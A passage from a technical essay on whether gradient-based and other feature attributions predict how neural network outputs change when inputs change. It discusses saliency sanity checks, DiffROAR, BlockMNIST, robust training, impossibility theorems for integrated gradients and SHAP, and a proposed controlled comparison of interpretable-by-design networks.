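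Even then, a feature with a contribution of zero can affect the output, as the second feature in the B-cos unit did, and a reader may wrongly conclude that it made no difference. Guide Labs' agreement condition rules out this mistake by requiring the attribution to predict the effects of specified changes. Contributions that sum exactly to the output predict the effect of at most one change, removing every feature at once, and only if the model then returns zero.

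## Whether the gradient predicts what happens when the input changes

An ordinary network's gradient can badly mispredict the effect of a change as large as erasing a word or covering an object. If designing or training a model for explanation helps at all, its gradient should predict these effects more accurately.

### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested a weaker requirement, that a heatmap should depend on what the network has learned. They first replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working back towards the input, and compared the heatmap at each step with the original. They then trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

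They included Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero as it passes back through each ReLU.

| Attribution | After randomising the weights | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | The signs change almost at once, but the outline of the object remains | The signs change, but the object remains visible |
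| Guided Backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes, but still highlights the object |

Multiplying by the input explains the third row. If an image has the pixel values (0, 0, 1, 1) and the gradient is (5, −3, 2, −4), gradient times input is (0, 0, 2, −4). If the gradient becomes (−1, 4, −3, 2) after randomisation, the product is (0, 0, −3, 2). The two gradients are unrelated, but both products highlight the last two pixels because the first two are black.

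A heatmap that traces an object's outline is no evidence that the network has learned anything, because an untrained network can produce one too. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single three-by-three filter, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby units are active. In an even patch of sky, those units are all in the same state, so the gradient is constant there and the edges of objects stand out.

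The test does detect some empty explanations. The recipe in the last section, which reproduces any output exactly, gives each feature a contribution of f(x)·xᵢ²/‖x‖². Randomising the weights changes only the common factor f(x), so the ranking of features by the size of their contributions stays the same and the recipe fails the test.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later found that the test's outcome varied with the randomisation technique. It also suggests that gradients might pass because random weights make the function less smooth. This would add noise to the gradient and change the heatmap, whether or not the heatmap had been a good explanation.

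*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. The heatmaps from plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the right object and changed when the network was untrained, so both methods passed. The paper concludes that the original result depends on the data and is no reason to prefer one method to the other. In a photograph of a single object, a trained and an untrained network may both respond mainly to that object, so similar heatmaps aren't necessarily a fault in the method.

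Designers of interpretable networks still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomising the weights of a vision transformer designed to be interpretable changed its maps a great deal. The paper presents this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but the test can show only that the maps depend on the weights. The gradient of an ordinary classifier also depends on its weights, so passing the test gives a built-in explanation no advantage over that gradient.

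In *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite the sanity checks as a reason to build interpretable networks and write that Grad-CAM maps are often only weakly tied to what a network has learned. But Grad-CAM passed those checks in the original experiments.

### Retraining on the highest-ranked pixels

A more demanding test is whether the pixels with the largest gradients contain the information needed to recognise the image. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) extended a method by Hooker and colleagues to test this in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*. They trained new networks on images with pixels removed, so that the result would not be distorted by gaps the networks had never seen.

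Their procedure, DiffROAR, starts with a trained network and ranks the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient. It then makes two copies of the dataset. The first keeps only the top k per cent of pixels in each image and the second only the bottom k per cent, with every other pixel set to zero. A new network of the same type learns from each copy, and the score is

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

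If the new networks reach 80 and 60 per cent, for example, the score is 20 points. A random ranking would score zero on average. A negative score means that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest.

Shah and colleagues compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. In adversarial training, the software alters each training image within a fixed limit to maximize the network's error, and the network learns to classify the altered image correctly.

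| Data and network | Score with ordinary training | Score with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers, small fully connected network | Positive | Positive and much higher |
| Fashion-MNIST, small fully connected network | About the same as a random ranking for most k | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 (ImageNet photographs in 10 broad classes), ResNet-18 | Negative for k below 40% | Mostly positive |
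| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Negative for k below 40% | Mostly positive |

On the house-number dataset, with 10 per cent of the pixels kept, the adversarially trained networks scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than the ordinary ones. Allowing larger alterations during training raised the scores on all four datasets. Gradients of the loss gave similar results, so the arbitrary function g(x) in the softmax argument can't be the cause.

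DiffROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may not be what the original network used. The new network could also learn to infer the class from the pattern of blank pixels, because the gradient used to choose them depends on the original network's prediction. Similarly, a selecting network can encode its answer in its choice of pixel. Comparing the top pixels with the bottom ones doesn't rule out that the new network uses the pattern, because both patterns come from the same gradient.

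### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

To avoid these problems, Shah and colleagues built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew where the evidence was. Each image has two blocks stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square patch of lines that is the same for both classes.

Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both classified 99.99 per cent of the test images correctly, and blanking out the patch almost never changed a prediction. Yet the gradients of the ordinary networks highlighted both the patch and the digit, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

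Shah and colleagues call the cause "feature leakage". They hypothesize that the gradient highlights places where the evidence appears in other images, even if it isn't there in this one. To test this, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit was always at the top. The gradients of ordinary networks then highlighted only the digit.

They also proved a result for simplified data, in which each input is a row of blocks and the signal sits in one block chosen at random from the first half. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, one of the classifiers with the widest possible margin between the classes has a loss gradient of the same size in every block of the first half and zero in the second half, where the signal never appears. The gradient therefore doesn't show which block of the first half contains the signal in a given input.

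Whether this is a failure depends on what the gradient is for. Suppose that one of five features is +1 or −1, the others are 0, and the class is the sign of the non-zero feature. The function

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

classifies every input correctly. At (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) its gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which highlights four features that contain no signal. But the gradient predicts the effect of every change exactly, since raising x₂ to 1 really does raise the output by 1. Gradient times input also gives the correct contributions, (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The leakage here comes from reading a sensitivity as a contribution. In BlockMNIST, multiplying by the input wouldn't be enough to remove it, because the patch isn't blank.

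The same example suggests why adversarial training helps, which Shah and colleagues leave as an open question. In their experiment on similar data, an adversary could shift each feature by up to 0.35. That turns (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) into (0.65, −0.35, −0.35, −0.35, −0.35), and f falls from 1 to −0.75, so the classifier gets the class wrong. A robust network has to ignore small values. It could do this by replacing each xᵢ in the sum with

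ReLU(xᵢ − ½) − ReLU(−xᵢ − ½)

which is zero whenever xᵢ is between −½ and ½. The output is then 0.5 for the original input and 0.15 for the altered one, so the class stays correct. The gradient at the original input is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the adversarially trained networks in the experiment likewise highlighted only the feature with the signal.

The robust function passes the BlockMNIST test, but its gradient is worse at predicting the effects of large input changes. Setting x₂ to −1 lowers its output by 0.5, although the gradient for x₂ is zero. The non-robust sum's gradient correctly predicts the effect of the same change. A network's gradients can therefore highlight the right features without predicting what happens when those features change.

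### Why robust training tidies the gradient

The gradients of robust image classifiers also tend to look more sensible to people. To explain this, Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, distinguish changes that turn an image into another realistic image from changes that don't, such as adding random specks. Researchers call the set of realistic inputs the data manifold. Srinivas and Bordt prove that if a model is more robust to changes that leave the manifold than to changes along it, its gradient lies approximately along the manifold.

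Suppose two features are always equal in the data. The functions 3x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ both equal 2x₁ on all realistic inputs, so they are equally accurate. The first has the gradient (3, −1), so its output changes strongly if the features move apart, which never happens in the data. The second has the gradient (1, 1), which points along the line of realistic inputs. This is also the shortest gradient of any linear function that fits these data, so penalizing the gradient's size would select the second function.

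This may explain why a plain gradient penalty worked so well in Srinivas and Fleuret's score-matching experiment. Making the gradient as short as possible removes the parts that aren't needed for realistic images. Srinivas and Bordt confirm the off-manifold effect for gradient penalties, adversarial training and randomised smoothing, another robustness technique. They compared each model's gradients with those of a generative model, and the alignment between the two correlated well with off-manifold robustness. More robustness isn't always better, though, as they also identify a regime of "excessive robustness" that affects both alignment and accuracy.

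The gradients (3, −1) and (1, 1) each describe their own function perfectly, so being well aligned doesn't make a gradient more faithful. Robust training usefully changes the function to one whose gradient people find easier to understand, but it doesn't make the gradient accurate over larger distances.

### What a complete attribution can't reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that complete attributions such as integrated gradients do worse than the plain gradient for many purposes. These attributions are supposed to do better because they use information from more than one point.

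In their setting, a user knows only the attribution and wants to choose between two hypotheses about how the model behaves when one feature changes by up to δ. A loan applicant might want to know whether a higher credit score would raise or lower her chance of approval. The user's rule has a specificity, the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and a sensitivity, the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case over all models that fit the hypothesis. Tossing a coin gives ½ and ½, and always choosing the same answer gives 1 and 0, so guessing always gives a sum of 1. The theorem states that no rule can do better:

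specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

This requires three assumptions. First, the attribution method must be complete and linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, meet both conditions. Second, the baseline must include values outside the range of changes being considered. Third, the class of possible models must contain functions that behave in either of the two ways near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

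The proof builds two models that behave differently near the input but have the same attribution. Each model depends on a single feature, so completeness makes that feature's attribution equal to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline. The baseline is far from x, so adjusting the function there can produce any attribution without changing the function's behaviour near x.

For example, take x = 2, a baseline of 0 and changes of up to ½. Both of these functions are −1 at the baseline and 0 at x:

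- The first rises in a straight line from −1 at 0 to −½ at 1.5, then rises with slope 1, reaching 0 at 2 and ½ at 2.5.
- The second rises from −1 at 0 to ½ at 1.5, then falls with slope −1, reaching 0 at 2 and −½ at 2.5.

Integrated gradients gives both models an attribution of 1. Increasing the feature raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, so the user can't tell from the attribution which model they have. The plain gradients, 1 and −1, do distinguish them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always be used to detect whether a model is sensitive to a feature if the changes are small enough. For larger changes, the gradient can also fail.

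The theorem limits what anyone can infer from integrated gradients and SHAP, even though these methods satisfy completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey misread it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata at once.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions might predict better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and tested how well attributions predicted the direction of the effect and whether it was large. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, perhaps because those networks were simpler. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. Each image feature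 was a single pixel, so these results don't show how well heatmaps predict the effect of removing a whole object.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs instead. Suppose that a 5 per cent change in a feature can alter the output by more than 1 per cent, and that the model's slope never exceeds 1. By their formula, five random trials would detect this effect 92 per cent of the time for one feature. Ten features together would require about 20,000 trials to push the detection rate above 90 per cent. An attribution that reliably predicted such effects would therefore save a lot of computation.

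### Which restrictions on the model help

The theorem assumes a rich class of models, and intrinsic designs restrict that class. In a linear model, the coefficients predict how the output changes with any change in the input, so some restrictions are enough to make the gradient predictive.

Limiting the steepness of the function doesn't make the gradient predict what happens when the input changes. The slopes in the example above never exceed 1, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem still holds for complete and linear methods if every model has bounded slope, which a penalty on the size of the gradient encourages.

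If a ReLU network has no biases, integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient times input, so dividing a feature's attribution by its value gives the exact local slope. This rules out pairs like the one above. But the attribution doesn't show how far the input can change before the slope changes. At the input (2, 1), the bias-free functions x₁ and x₁ − 5·ReLU(x₁ − 2.1x₂) both equal 2 and both have the attribution (2, 0). If x₁ rises to 2.5, the first increases to 2.5 and the second falls to 0.5.

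Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) investigate which restrictions make the plain gradient useful in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with every function the model could be, given what is already known about it, and keep those that match its prediction at one input. They then keep only those that also match the explanation of that prediction. They call the explanation informative if this second step reduces the complexity of the remaining set, measured by how well its functions can fit random labels.

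By this definition, the gradient isn't informative if the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1, because one can give any such function the required gradient by altering it only in a tiny neighbourhood of the input. The gradient is also uninformative if the model could be any function that is nearly linear but has small, steep wiggles. Bounding the gradient's size isn't enough to make it informative, but adding a bound on how fast it can change is.

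That second bound matters because it limits the error in predicting a change. If moving a distance s can change the gradient by at most βs, then after a change v in the input

|f(x + v) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·v| ≤ (β/2)·‖v‖²

The slope changes by at most βs over a distance s, and adding up these changes along the length of v gives the right-hand side. With β = 0.1, the prediction can be off by up to 0.05 for an input change of length 1 and up to 5 for one of length 10. Guide Labs' agreement condition requires the same kind of limit, with the tolerance ξ in place of (β/2)·‖v‖².

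This bound helps the gradient more than it helps integrated gradients. The functions ½x and 1.5x − ½x² are both smooth, and both rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients therefore gives both an attribution of 1 at x = 2, although their slopes there are ½ and −½. The attribution averages the slope over the distance from the baseline, so it reliably indicates the slope at the input only if the baseline is close enough or the function is nearly straight.

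A nonlinear ReLU network doesn't meet the condition, because its gradient jumps at every kink. Günther and colleagues also propose reporting the gradient together with a distance r within which it changes no faster than a stated rate. They prove that this is informative for differentiable functions with bounded slope. For a ReLU network, OpenBox's region boundaries provide similar information. The stability measure for SENNs is also similar, but it gives an estimate rather than a guarantee.

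An attribution can be uninformative even when the model is interpretable by design. Günther and colleagues study additive models, which are sums of one-feature functions and are usually considered interpretable. SHAP recovers each feature's own effect exactly in these models. But if the one-feature functions can be decision trees of any depth, SHAP isn't informative, because knowing a feature's effect at one value reveals almost nothing about its effect at another. The advantage of an additive model is that people can plot each function and see the feature's effect at every value, which a list of attributions for one input doesn't show.

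Their results also have limits. The analysis covers tabular data, and an explanation counts as informative even if it reduces the complexity only slightly. They expect many of the results to carry over to gradients smoothed over a small neighbourhood, but say integrated gradients might behave differently.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a further difficulty that arises when developers retrain a model. If two features are nearly identical in the data, one training run may produce 2x₁ and another 2x₂. A faithful ranking puts x₁ first for one model and x₂ first for the other, so a ranking that must order the two features can't be both faithful to each model and stable across them. The proof relies only on this kind of variation between models, known as the Rashomon effect, so a model isn't exempt because it is called interpretable. A training method that consistently chose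 x₁ + x₂ would avoid the problem, and a penalty on the size of the gradient favours that choice. But instability across training runs doesn't make any one model's gradient wrong.

### Comparing models with and without the design

Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 don't isolate the effect of design on how well attributions predict what happens when the input changes. In Groß and colleagues' results, for example, both the explanation and the model differ. Jia and colleagues report that their network, which compares parts of an image with learned prototypes, is more causally faithful than earlier interpretable models, but this doesn't show whether any interpretable model does better than a gradient on an ordinary network.

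*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* includes a more controlled comparison. Guide Labs trained two types of language model with and without its concept module, using amounts of computation that differed by a factor of up to 1,000. For each type, the module had a small, fixed effect on how performance scaled. The models with the module also did better on the company's interpretability metrics as computation increased. This is good evidence about how much the design hurts performance, but weaker evidence about its benefit, since an ordinary model has no concept module for those metrics to score.

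Shah and colleagues' experiments on BlockMNIST come closest to what is needed, because the architecture and data were the same and only the training differed. But the experiments compared heatmaps with the known location of the digit, and the example with five features shows that a gradient can pass such a test and still mispredict the effect of a large change to the input.

A decisive experiment would use one task and one list of changes to the input, fixed in advance and ranging from slightly dimming an object to removing it. Researchers would train several pairs of networks. The two networks in each pair would differ only in the design constraint, and their accuracy would be matched as closely as possible. Both would see inputs with missing parts during training, because otherwise the ordinary network would be at a disadvantage when the test removed something. The researchers would compute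 the plain gradient and integrated gradients on both networks, along with any attribution specific to the design, and compare the change in output that each method predicted with the actual change.

Comparing attributions between ordinary and robust networks would require measuring each attribution's error relative to the actual change in output. Suppose an ordinary network's output falls by 0.50 and its attribution predicts a fall of 0.40, while a robust network's output falls by 0.05 and its attribution predicts no change. The errors are 0.10 and 0.05, so the robust network looks better, although its attribution missed the effect completely.

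A third group of networks should have a similarly strong but irrelevant constraint, like the random gene network in Erion and colleagues' experiment. If the intended constraint made the attributions predict changes better than in both other groups, its designers would have a good case for calling those attributions intrinsic. If the plain gradient improved as much under the irrelevant constraint, the benefit would come from a smoother model. If the designers' own attribution improved but the plain gradient on the same network didn't, the improvement would come from the rule for computing the attribution.
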